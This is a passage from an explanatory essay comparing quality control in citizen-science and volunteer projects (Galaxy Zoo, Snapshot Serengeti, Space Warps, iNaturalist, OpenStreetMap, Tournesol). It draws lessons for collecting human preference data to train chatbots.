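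No large labelling campaign appears to have adopted Wikibench since the study. The participants stated that any wider use of their data on Wikipedia would first need a strong consensus. *WikiAnnotate* (Ross, 2026) describes a newer project that pays experienced editors to assess whole articles. Ross builds software at Wiki Education, which helps university students edit Wikipedia, and wants better tools for measuring the effects of AI-written text. The existing quality model counts features such as citations, headings and images, so it cannot distinguish a good article from a chatbot's imitation of one.

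WikiAnnotate accepts only people with at least 1,000 edits and pays them $21 to assess five articles, which should take 30 to 60 minutes. At $4.20 per assessment, assessing 100,000 articles once each would cost $420,000. Ross asks for detailed ratings of several aspects of quality, including faults typical of AI text. This should make disagreements easier to understand, since two people who give an article different overall ratings may disagree only about its sources.

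## Zooniverse: many volunteers classify the same image

Wikibench's editors settled labels by discussing them, which would take tens of thousands of hours for a large dataset. On the citizen-science platform Zooniverse, many people judge the same image separately, and researchers combine their answers by formula. This works well for images, but for preference data some of the formulas can count unusual taste as poor work.

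### How many votes an image gets

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to describe the shapes of galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo* (2011) reports that each galaxy in the first phase received at least 20 classifications and 38 on average. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) reports that the second phase needed about 60 million responses over 14 months to cover 304,122 galaxies. The project publishes vote fractions as well as raw counts. If 14 of 20 people see a spiral, the fraction is 0.7, and astronomers can decide for themselves whether that is high enough.

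*Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) describes how the project adjusted these fractions. The project measured how consistently each volunteer's answers matched everyone else's, gave less weight to the least consistent volunteers, and repeated the calculation with the new weights. About 95% of volunteers kept their full weight. The adjustment mattered most for a few volunteers who kept reporting "artifact", meaning a fault in the image. That answer skips the remaining questions and brings up the next galaxy, so *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) suggests that these volunteers mainly wanted to see many galaxies. They worked so fast that they influenced the totals far more than their number would suggest.

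Snapshot Serengeti asks volunteers to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in Tanzania. It varies the number of votes with the difficulty of the picture. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, list four conditions for retiring a picture, which means no longer showing it:

- The first five people all answer "nothing here".
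- Ten people in total answer "nothing here".
- Ten people name the same species.
- Twenty-five people have named an animal, even if they disagree about which.

The species with the most votes becomes the label, even without a majority. If seven people say wildebeest, five say buffalo and three say topi, the label is wildebeest. Volunteers classified pictures faster than the cameras took them, so the site showed old pictures again, and pictures of animals ended up with 26 classifications on average.

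### Checking the volunteers against experts

*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared the volunteers' combined labels with experts' labels for 3,829 randomly chosen pictures. The labels matched for 3,750 pictures, or 97.9%. In 29 of the other 79, the experts couldn't identify the animal. Volunteers had no "I don't know" button, because people had overused one in an early test.

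Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. Combining five votes raised accuracy to 90%, ten votes to 95%, and twenty or more to about 98%.

The 97.9% figure may be slightly too high. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or found a picture difficult, but nobody rechecked the other pictures, so any mistake the expert and the volunteers shared was counted as correct. The test also left out pictures in which volunteers had typically reported more than one species. The 2015 comparison included such pictures and gave 96.6% across 4,149 sets of pictures.

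Accuracy was 100% for giraffes but only 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves. Volunteers tended to report civets, genets and striped hyenas that weren't there, and accuracy on these species stayed low even with 30 votes. Swanson and colleagues suggest that people see rare animals too seldom to learn them and are especially eager to report one. Volunteers who share that eagerness make the same mistakes, so extra votes don't cancel them out.

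Rare cases can be the most important ones in alignment data. A dataset could be 98% correct overall but have the wrong label on half of the requests for help with a crime. A project would discover this only by checking a separate sample of those requests, as the Serengeti researchers did for rare species.

Disagreement among volunteers was a good guide to where the mistakes were. Swanson and colleagues measured it with an evenness score, where $p_i$ is species *i*'s share of the votes and *S* is the number of species named:

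$$\text{evenness} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

A unanimous vote scores 0, a 9–1 split between two species scores 0.47, and a 7–3 split scores 0.88. Experts confirmed 99.8% of the labels that scored below 0.5, but only 71% of those above 0.75. Snapshot Serengeti can therefore save its experts' time by sending them only the contested pictures. But when volunteers split 7–3 over two chatbot answers, there may be no mistake for an expert to correct.

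### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Counting every vote equally wastes information if some people are better than others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable people are without knowing any of the right answers. It gives each labeller an error table, which records how often that person gives each answer when the truth is, say, a lion or a hyena. The method has four steps:

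1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at each true label.
2. Compare each person's answers with those guesses to fill in the error tables.
3. Use the tables to work out new probabilities for the true labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose three volunteers label eight pictures, each of which shows a lion or a hyena:

| Picture | Ana | Ben | Cem | Majority |
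|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lion | lion | lion | lion |
| 2 | lion | hyena | lion | lion |
| 3 | lion | lion | hyena | lion |
| 4 | hyena | lion | lion | lion |
| 5 | hyena | lion | hyena | hyena |
| 6 | hyena | lion | hyena | hyena |
| 7 | hyena | hyena | lion | hyena |
| 8 | hyena | hyena | lion | hyena |

If the majority is right, Ana recognised three of the four lions and all four hyenas, while Ben and Cem each recognised three lions and two hyenas. With so few pictures, it is sensible to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that nobody looks perfect. Ana's rates are then 4/6 for lions and 5/6 for hyenas, and Ben's and Cem's are 4/6 and 3/6.

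In picture 4, Ana saw a hyena and the other two saw a lion. Half of the pictures show lions on the first guess, so the two possibilities have these weights:

$$\text{lion: } \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = 0.074 \qquad \text{hyena: } \tfrac12 \times \tfrac56 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.104$$

The chance of a lion is 0.074 divided by the sum of the two, or 42%. The label for picture 4 changes to hyena, against the majority vote, because Ben and Cem often call hyenas lions and Ana doesn't. The other seven labels stay the same. If the second round starts from the new labels, Ana has made no mistakes, and the chance that picture 4 shows a hyena rises to 87%.

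Ana's reputation rests entirely on having agreed with Ben or Cem on the other pictures. This is reasonable only if people's answers are independent given the true label, an assumption that *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends it on the grounds that crowd workers rarely know one another. But if one person ran both Ben's and Cem's accounts and always voted the same way with each, the two accounts would win every vote, and Ana would appear to be the unreliable one.

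### Test images in Space Warps

Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, measured reliability directly with test items. Its volunteers searched for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant objects. About 37,000 people made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images in eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*).

At first, two in every five images were tests. Half of these contained a simulated lens and half were images that experts had found to be empty. After each test, the site told the volunteer whether the answer was right. The share of tests had fallen to one in ten by the time a volunteer had seen 60 images. About 18 of a newcomer's first 60 answers therefore produced no new data, a considerable loss when many people leave early.

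The project's software kept a running error table for each volunteer and used it to update the odds that an image contained a lens:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{this vote} \mid \text{lens})}{P(\text{this vote} \mid \text{no lens})}$$

Each image started with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The project dropped images that fell below 1 in 10 million and treated those above 95% as candidates. If every volunteer who sees an image gives the same answer, the number of votes needed depends on their accuracy:

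| Volunteers' accuracy | "No lens" votes to drop an image | "Lens" votes to make it a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 6 |
| 70% | 9 | 14 |

Images typically needed about ten votes. The system found around 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weight for every volunteer, the system never found as many as 80% in the first stage, or 60% in a second, harder stage. They had chosen simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see, so the system probably missed a larger share of the real ones.

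The software ran only once a night, so volunteers kept classifying images that had already passed a threshold. About 3.7 million classifications, a third of the number people made, would have been enough. A project that wants to save its volunteers' time should update the odds after every classification.

Other projects can use the method too. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018) applied it to old Galaxy Zoo 2 votes and found that it would have classified galaxies four to five times as fast. Adding a machine classifier made the process at least eight times as fast as the original.

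In *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn*, volunteers and a deep-learning model called Zoobot together classified more than 41,000 galaxies. The project left the volunteers' votes unweighted because weighting would have affected few people and because disagreement sometimes leads to unexpected discoveries (*Galaxy Zoo*, 2025).

The same division of labour for preferences, with a reward model handling the easy comparisons and people handling the rest, would require a way to tell which comparisons are easy. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models barely distinguish contested pairs from unanimous ones, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which pairs need people.

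### Are the busiest volunteers the best?

Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven Zooniverse projects that started in 2010. Over the first 180 days of each, 100,386 people gave 129,540 hours of work. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for an American undergraduate research assistant, those hours would have cost about $1.55 million.

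Across the seven projects, the busiest 10% of volunteers supplied between 71% and 88% of the classifications, with an average of 79%. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.85. About 73% of volunteers never came back after their first day, and they supplied only 15% of the work.

The busiest 10% of volunteers took about 14% less time per classification than the rest. They generally hadn't been faster on their first day, so Sauermann and Franzoni conclude that they got faster with practice. These results are about speed, and fast volunteers aren't necessarily careful, as Galaxy Zoo's artifact-clickers showed.

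Space Warps provides better evidence on accuracy. Marshall and colleagues measured each person's contribution by combining the number and quality of their answers, and found that 375 people, 1% of the volunteers, made 90% of the total contribution. Almost everyone who classified very many images scored high on skill. The link between volume and skill is probably weaker than it looks, because the software gave newcomers no credit for skill until they had answered test images. People who did badly may also have left sooner. About half of the crowd's total skill belonged to people who had seen fewer than ten test images, so many occasional visitors could have done the work well if they had stayed.

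Space Warps depended on 375 people, but this did little harm because they were good at a task with right answers. If 375 people supplied 90% of a preference dataset, the data would mostly reflect their tastes, however careful they were. Capping each person's votes would limit this influence but also discard some of the most careful work.

Where volunteers live would also matter much more for alignment data than for image classification. Americans and Kenyans should agree on whether a picture shows a giraffe, but they may disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion. *Quantifying online citizen science* reports that 59% of participants in Zooniverse projects such as Galaxy Zoo were in the United States and 25% in Europe.

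Reading also takes longer than looking at a picture. If comparing two chatbot answers takes two minutes, collecting ten votes on each of 100,000 pairs would take about 33,000 hours. That is almost twice as many hours as the average project in Sauermann and Franzoni's study received in its first six months.

### iNaturalist's two-thirds rule

On iNaturalist, people post photographs of plants and animals for others to identify. An observation can become "Research Grade", and so suitable for sharing with scientists, when more than two-thirds of identifiers agree on the species (iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*). Two out of three is not enough (loarie, 2019, *2/3 identifiers agree, but observation not research grade*), but two out of two is, so an observation can qualify once one person proposes a species and another agrees.

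The second person can see the first person's answer and confirm it with an "Agree" button. According to a post on iNaturalist (2019), people should press it only if they can identify the organism themselves. Another post, on iNaturalist (2024), is a complaint about "gamers" who identify things they don't know in order to climb the site's rankings.

Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time and, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong species half the time. If they work separately, 97% of the identifications they agree on are right. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time, that figure falls to 87%. If the second person always copies, it falls to 80%, the same as for one person alone.

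Copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. If two people have given the same wrong name, one dissenter lowers agreement to two-thirds, and the observation loses its status. If a third person has copied the wrong name, one dissenter lowers agreement only to three-quarters, so removing the status takes two dissenters.

Despite this risk, iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct* reports high accuracy in an experiment in which volunteers rechecked observations. Of the 13 Research Grade observations they found to be wrong, eight were on the wrong branch of the tree of life, and three had a more precise name than the photograph justified. The volunteers added their answers to the ordinary pages, where they could presumably see the earlier ones, so copying may have raised the 95% estimate too.

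iNaturalist has no reputation scores. Its formula for combining identifications even gives a slight advantage to dissenters because, according to iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*, they often turn out to be correct. Dawid and Skene's method does the opposite for people who dissent often.

### How a minority's taste becomes an error

Reliability weighting can go badly wrong on preferences. Suppose five careful people compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers. In 50 pairs, one answer contains a false claim, and all five people reject it. In the other 50, the answers differ only in length. Three of the five prefer short answers and two prefer long ones, so the majority always favours the short one. The table compares them with someone who flips a coin:

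| Person | Matches on false claims | Matches on length | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Prefers long answers | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Flips a coin | about 25 | about 25 | about 50 |

By this measure, the two people who prefer long answers score no better than the coin-flipper, although they caught every false claim. A project that used their error tables to weight votes would give their votes no weight, even on questions of fact.

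The result is worse when more pairs differ only in length. With 80 such pairs and 20 with false claims, the two people match the majority only 20% of the time, so the method treats their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Space Warps did this deliberately, because a volunteer who is always wrong about lenses is as informative as one who is always right. Here, if the two people noticed a false claim that the other three had missed, their votes would count in favour of the answer containing it.

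Methods designed for preferences can make the same mistake. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes an earlier method that in effect mixes two Bradley–Terry models, one with every score reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by the probability that the vote reflects the true preference rather than its opposite. It assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalizes the minority that don't fit. In the example, that minority would include every vote for a long answer.

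Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They assume each pair has a hidden "true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, up from 12% when all votes counted equally. Huang and colleagues left ties out of training and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable people agreed on them. With the paper's standard setting and equally reliable voters, a 3–2 split gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote.

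Chatbots trained this way generally did better on standard tests. One model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. These tests use an AI judge with a single standard, so they don't show whether the method serves people with minority tastes less well. Leaving out contested pairs is gentler than training on the majority's choice, but it doesn't teach the model that people disagree about them.

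It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which labellers are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for an item as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. Most results still improved, which suggests that leaving out contested pairs may account for much of the gain.

In the MultiPref results, the people with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled too few items for a stable estimate. In a volunteer project where 73% of volunteers come only once, a filter based on such scores would mainly remove people it has almost no data on.

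### Separating taste from carelessness

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each group of people its own true label for each item. A person who differs from the majority but agrees with their own group counts as reliable, while a person who agrees with neither looks careless.

In a simulation with 150 labellers, about 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority. Five labellers labelled each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed about more items, a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods recovered fewer of the minority's true labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and was almost as accurate as the other methods on the majority's labels. Its estimates of labellers' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method.

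Small groups need many more votes per item. A group that made up 30% of labellers needed five for 92% accuracy, while one that made up 10% needed more than 15. With five random votes per item, there is a 59% chance that nobody from the 10% group sees a given item. Recruiting more people from that group would take less effort than collecting more votes from everyone.

On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of how people would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues divided people by age, race, gender and education, traits that may have little to do with how people judge offensive language. A preference for short answers might not vary with these traits either. Asking for these details also conflicts with letting people take part anonymously, as compar:IA does.

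*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to give the same labels, then takes a majority vote within each group, so it doesn't need personal details. This would separate the two tastes in the example, since people with the same taste agree on all 100 pairs and people with different tastes agree on only 50. But twenty fake accounts that vote together would also form a group, and a project that gave every group a say would give one to whoever created the accounts.

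Grouping also needs enough votes from each person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that its three labellers per post are too few to distinguish a real difference in standards from one person misreading the text.

Test items with an obvious fault are a simpler way to identify careless people. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses test items for preference labelling and models each labeller as sometimes attentive and sometimes answering at random. If a project used ten pairs, each with one plainly broken answer, someone flipping a coin would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Attentive people should pass whether they like long answers or short ones. The project should keep matters of taste out of the test, or it would again select people who agree with the test's author.

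Repeating a question is also fair to minority tastes, because it compares people only with themselves. But removing inconsistent labellers can still shift the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that greater inconsistency was associated with lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so removing these labellers could leave data with higher harm ratings.

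## OpenStreetMap: edits go live first and are checked later

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. It holds a single version of each road, shop and border. When one volunteer moves a road, the new position replaces the old one immediately, and other mappers correct it later if it is wrong. This takes far less work than the method used on Zooniverse, where a picture may need ten or more answers before it gets a label. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and the correction has to reach everyone who has copied the map.

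### How mappers check one another

Mappers upload their edits in batches called changesets. Like Wikipedia, the map keeps earlier versions, so others can undo a bad edit. OpenStreetMap (2018) calls this approach "soft security" and says it works because people who want to help massively outnumber those who don't.

Some checking happens by accident, when people notice a wrong name on their own street. Other mappers use tools such as OSMCha, a program for reviewing changesets, to look for problems. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* gives the example of a simple rule that flags any changeset that deletes more than 1,000 objects. The rule also flags people cleaning up someone else's bad edits, and a vandal can avoid it by splitting the deletions across several changesets.

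If an edit looks like an honest mistake, mappers are supposed to write to its author politely and wait 24 to 48 hours before reverting it. If it is plainly malicious or obscene, they revert it right away and ask questions at the same time. Serious cases go to the Data Working Group, which acts for the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the project. The group filed 346 cases in three months, according to the Foundation's *Data Working Group 2018 Q3 Case Report* (2018).

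The group can block accounts, typically for 0 to 96 hours. A zero-hour block prevents the mapper from uploading anything else until they have logged in and read the message. In autumn 2026, the group used one on a mapper after several people had raised concerns about the mapper's sources (OpenStreetMap's *chunchun00 blocked by SomeoneElse*). A labelling project could easily copy this, and it would have suited the Aya contributor who misunderstood the task and submitted 3,684 entries.

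Reverts can do damage too. Liotier (2026), in *My changesets reverted without even an attempt to contact me*, complains that a very experienced mapper undid three large changesets around Kampala and left distorted shapes behind. This is one side of a dispute, but the distortion is plausible because lines consist of separate points, and reverting becomes difficult once other people have edited the same objects.

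### The renaming of New York

On 10 August 2018, a user changed New York City's name in OpenStreetMap to "Jewtropolis" and gave several landmarks names taken from neo-Nazi memes, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). Mappers removed the name within two hours and blocked the user. Almost three weeks later, the vandalized name appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and the bike-sharing service CitiBike. All three used maps from Mapbox, a company that combines OpenStreetMap with other sources.

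Mapbox's own software flagged the edit on 16 August because it changed a major feature. But the software did not treat the wording as an additional risk, because the word "Jew" occurs in many legitimate labels. A human reviewer then approved the new name by mistake, although Mapbox blocked all the user's other edits. Gundersen reports in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that the name was live for four hours from 08:30 UTC on 30 August, and that Mapbox fixed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it. Apps using Mapbox's software had more than 420 million monthly users, according to VentureBeat, though only a small fraction of them would have looked at New York that morning.

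Gundersen, Mapbox's chief executive, blamed a design that let an edit through after one person's mistake. Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes a day and blocked around 50 acts of vandalism, or one in 1,400. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare. If reviewers wrongly approved 1% of the vandalism, one case would get through every two days. If two independent reviewers had to approve each change, one case would get through every 200 days. Mapbox promised to add redundant reviews.

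When the reviewer approved the name, it had been gone from OpenStreetMap for six days. Comparing the edit with the current map would have been an easier check, and it would have shown that mappers had already rejected the name.

### Which errors a snapshot keeps

Two weeks after the incident, the Data Working Group discussed how to tell companies about reverts without giving "every schoolkid troll" a target. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018 09 13* (2018) record that the group decided to refer one large data user to an experimental list of big reverts. A list of only the ID numbers of reverted edits would give vandals little to boast about, and companies' software could still read it.

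The number of errors in a copy of the map depends on how long each error stays in the original. Suppose vandals make 50 bad edits a day. If mappers remove each one after two hours, about four are on the map at any moment. If they remove 45 of each day's bad edits that quickly but take 30 days to find the other five, a copy will contain about 154 bad edits, 150 of them hard to notice. Leaving out edits less than two days old would remove the four obvious ones but only about ten of the 150.

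A snapshot of preference data, such as OASST2, has the same weakness, and its errors are harder to repair once someone has trained on them. Mapbox could fix its map within an hour because the slur was one label in a known place. A reward model has no separate entry for each vote, so the reliable way to remove a bad vote's influence is to delete it from the data and retrain the model. A project can at least give every vote a permanent ID and publish the IDs of any it later withdraws. Developers who record which snapshot they used can find out how many withdrawn votes they trained on and decide whether retraining is worthwhile.

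### More mappers, better maps?

Linus's Law, a saying among software developers, holds that mistakes are easy to find if enough people look for them. According to OpenStreetMap's summary, Haklay and colleagues tested this on OpenStreetMap in 2010 by comparing the accuracy of positions with the number of contributors per square kilometre. Goodchild and Li report in *Assuring the Quality of Volunteered Geographic Information* that accuracy improved as the number of contributors rose to 13, but not beyond that. In another study, Haklay compared the map with data from Britain's national mapping agency and found that positions differed by an average of 6 metres.

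The plateau has at least two plausible causes. Once a road is within a few metres of its true position, few people can see the error and correct it. Mappers also copy the same errors. Goodchild and Li point out that if a satellite image is misaligned, every point traced from it is displaced in the same way, so a fourteenth mapper who uses the same image will not correct the error.

The rise before the plateau may not be entirely due to the mappers either. Places with many contributors tend to be towns, which may have better images and more landmarks. The figure of 13 also concerns only positions and doesn't measure how many people it takes to notice that a shop has closed.

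Errors in obscure places can last for years. Goodchild and Li describe one on Wikimapia, a similar project in which volunteers label places. In 2009, someone with more than 40,000 contributions gave a golf course in California the name, address and description of another course about two kilometres away. The description mentioned rolling foothills and ocean views, which the mislabelled course doesn't have. Someone added a second entry in the correct place in late 2011, but the error was still there when Goodchild and Li wrote about it. They suggest that Wikimapia's awards encouraged people to add entries instead of correcting them, and that few people with local knowledge were looking.

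Goodchild and Li say their methods are less likely to work for opinions. Even on a map, pairs of mappers sometimes keep changing a feature's type back and forth because they disagree about what to call it. Bad preference votes are also harder to discover, because nobody comes across them in everyday life the way people find map errors while trying to get somewhere. A preference project that accepted every vote and waited for complaints would keep most of the bad ones, so it would have to schedule reviews of random samples.

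### Companies that pay mappers

By 2018, more than a million people had edited OpenStreetMap, but only about 5,000 did so on any given day. Some of the most active editors are paid, and Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have all hired mapping teams. *Curious Cases of Corporations in OpenStreetMap* counted more than 2,300 editors on corporate teams in 2020, up from about 1,000 in 2019. As of March 2020, members of these teams had been the last to edit nearly 17% of the world's road network by length.

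That figure credits a company with a whole stretch of road even if its employee only corrected the name, so companies didn't necessarily draw 17% of the roads. BloombergQuint's *Inside the ‘Wikipedia of Maps,’ Tensions Grow Over Corporate Influence* reports a different measure, the companies' share of all edits between March 2019 and March 2020, which was nearly 17%.

A few employees can account for much of the paid work. Slides from the project's 2019 conference, State of the Map, list 954 paid editors at ten companies, who made about 17 million edits in total. Mapbox's 40 editors made 4.5 million of these, or 26%.

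Tockner, Herfort and colleagues found in *Corporate mapping in OpenStreetMap* that corporate editing had fallen since 2021, although more companies seemed to be taking part. The fall came mainly from Meta, Apple and the mapping company Kaart, according to State of the Map's *Shifting trends in global evolution of corporate mapping in OSM* (2024). Between 2016 and 2024, 88% of corporate editing was in just 36 countries.

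The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Organised Editing Guidelines* (2018) apply to companies and to unpaid groups such as school classes. They mainly aim for transparency, for example by having teams tell the community which accounts edit for them. An earlier proposal, OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Directed Editing Policy/Imagico Draft*, explains why such teams might need special rules. Checking after publication works because each mapper can change relatively little in a day, which gives others time to find the errors, but fifty full-time employees can change far more than a town's few volunteers can check in their evenings.

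Enforcement is light. Rischard (2019), in *Organised Editing Guidelines now officially live*, explained that the Data Working Group would intervene if the community objected to a team's edits, but not merely because the team had ignored a guideline. This protects a teacher who forgets part of a form, but it also lets a company stay undisclosed until someone objects to its edits.

The evidence on how companies affect volunteers is fairly reassuring. Tockner and colleagues studied the United Arab Emirates, Colombia, Vietnam and Mexico in detail and found no general tendency for corporate editing to discourage other mappers. *Corporate Editing and Collective Intelligence in OpenStreetMap* (Grinberger, 2026) found that in several Southeast Asian countries between 2015 and 2025, corporate editing often made the map more complete, but some waves of it left the work less widely shared among mappers.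 These effects faded within about two years. Grinberger takes this as a sign of resilience, though it could also mean that the benefits don't last.

Neither study shows whether companies put roads in the right place on the map. Grinberger measured qualities such as completeness and detail, and Tockner and colleagues left accuracy to future research.

### If a firm supplied 17% of the votes

Labels from a company's paid staff in an open preference dataset would be harder to check than roads they drew in OpenStreetMap, because anyone can compare a road with a satellite image. If a firm's employees cast 17% of the votes on every pair of chatbot answers, they could reverse any majority of up to 60% among the other voters by all voting the same way. For example, if 60% of the others prefer answer A and every employee votes for answer B, A gets 0.83 × 60% = 49.8% of the votes and loses.

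The employees could vote as a bloc without being dishonest. They might be carefully following instructions to favour cautious answers, or answers in the style of the firm's own chatbot.

A preference project would therefore need stricter rules than OpenStreetMap's. It should accept votes from an organised team only if it can mark every one as the team's and publish the instructions the team received. It could not rely on complaints, because a vote cast under instructions looks the same as any other. The project should also have volunteers judge some of the same pairs as the firm, so that users can see how much the two groups differ and decide whether to give the firm's votes less weight.

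### Automatic detection and new mappers

Vandalism still takes up reviewers' time. One reviewer's recent comments on OpenStreetMap include two notes that they had reverted vandalism and a message asking another mapper to restore deleted names, with an offer of help. *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap* describes an earlier four-week trial in which its author checked roughly 1,200 changesets and commented on 283. About 45% of those 283 involved vandalism, or around one in ten of all those checked. This is an estimate of the rate across the whole map only if the checked changesets were a random sample.

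As of January 2022, OpenStreetMap had no automatic vandalism detection of its own, according to *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022). Researchers have built several detectors. Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *OVID*, compared theirs with four others on changesets from 2014 to 2019, half of them vandalism. The rates of false alarms below follow from the precision and recall they report:

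| Detector | Main evidence | Vandalism caught | Good changesets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSMPatrol | Hand-written rules | 96% | 82% |
| Ovid | The edits and their author's history | 83% | 20% |
| GloVe+CNN | The edits only | 73% | 17% |
| OSMWatchman | The edits, their surroundings and their author | 71% | 20% |
| WDVD | Mostly the author | 65% | 15% |

Ovid did best overall, but vandalism is much rarer in ordinary changesets than it was in the test. If 100 of 10,000 changesets were vandalism, Ovid would catch 83 of them and also flag about 2,000 good ones, so only about one in 25 flagged changesets would be vandalism. Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, which reverts edits automatically, is limited to a false-alarm rate about 200 times lower than Ovid's.

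Ovid probably flags new mappers' good changesets more often than average, because its inputs include when the author joined and how much they have edited. Tempelmeier and Demidova don't report a separate false alarm rate for beginners. Even at the average rate, a mapper who made five good changesets would have a 68% chance of at least one being flagged, if the errors were independent. On Wikipedia, well-meaning newcomers were less likely to stay after a revert, though a friendly question from a reviewer might do no harm.

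The training data may add to the problem. Tempelmeier and Demidova identified vandalism by looking for reverts whose comments used that word, and experienced mappers may sometimes have used it to describe beginners' mistakes.

GloVe+CNN shows that a detector can do fairly well without using information about an edit's author. It caught ten percentage points less vandalism than Ovid and raised slightly fewer false alarms, although the two programs also differ in other ways. The lower detection rate may be acceptable for the sake of treating beginners fairly, especially since vandals can fake experience. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* assumes that vandals won't try to evade detection, because OpenStreetMap had no detector to evade. If it adopted one that treated experienced accounts as less suspicious, a vandal could build up experience by making harmless edits for an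 evening.

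## Tournesol and Community Notes: limiting the weight of one person or one faction

OpenStreetMap accepts almost any edit and relies on other mappers to notice the bad ones. Tournesol and Community Notes instead limit in advance how much contributors can change the result. Tournesol, a Swiss association's website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, limits each person's weight so that fake accounts give their owner little extra influence. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, requires support from people who usually disagree, so a large faction can't win by numbers alone.

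### How Tournesol spreads trust

A Tournesol user picks two videos and moves a slider to say which one the site should recommend more widely, and by how much. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the procedure that has turned these comparisons into public scores since September 2023. It has six steps:

1. Give each user a trust score.
2. Turn trust into voting rights on each video.
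3. Work out each user's own scores for the videos they compared.
4. Put everyone's scores on a common scale.
5. Combine the scores, using the voting rights as weights.
6. Convert the results to a public scale from −100 to 100.

Trust starts with email addresses. An account gets the maximum trust of 1 if its owner confirms an address at a domain where nobody could easily create many accounts. The World Health Organization's domain qualifies, but the free email service Proton's doesn't.

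Other people gain trust when someone vouches for them. If a user vouches for *n* people, each receives 0.8/(5 + *n*) of that user's trust. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person therefore gives that person 0.13, and one who vouches for five people gives each 0.08. Without the 5, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, which would discourage people from vouching.

An attacker could vouch for fake accounts that then vouch for one another. Hoang and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Let $T_v$ be the trust of user *v*, and let $T_v^{-u}$ be the trust *v* would have if user *u* had vouched for nobody. With a decay factor β,

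$$\sum_v \left|T_v - T_v^{-u}\right| \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,T_u^{-u}$$

Across the whole site, one user's vouches add at most β/(1 − β) times the trust that user received. Tournesol sets β to 0.8, so the limit is four times. The user passes on at most 0.8 of their trust, the recipients pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on, and the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4.

A person would need many accounts to get near the limit. A fully trusted person with five fake accounts that all vouched for one another would add 0.62 of trust in total, and with 95 fake accounts they would add 3.2. Someone nobody trusts would add nothing, however many accounts they created.

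### Votes for people nobody has vouched for

Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to have some say too. For each video, the software therefore raises everyone with little trust to the same minimum vote. It sets this minimum so that the extra weight it hands out comes to no more than

$$2 + 0.1 \times \text{total trust of the video's raters}$$

Suppose 10 fully trusted people and 50 wholly untrusted people have publicly rated a video. The total trust is 10, so the allowance is 2 + 1 = 3 votes, and each untrusted person gets 0.06 of a vote. Together, the 50 untrusted people hold 3 of the 13 votes, or 23%.

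If an attacker adds 450 fake accounts, the 500 untrusted accounts still share three votes. The attacker holds 2.7 of those votes, and the 50 honest people share the other 0.3. The rule protects trusted raters from fake accounts, but it doesn't protect honest people who lack a trusted email address.

Untrusted accounts can have the most influence on videos with few trusted raters. If only one trusted person has rated a video, untrusted accounts can together count for up to 2.1 votes, or 68% of the total.

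### From a slider to a common scale

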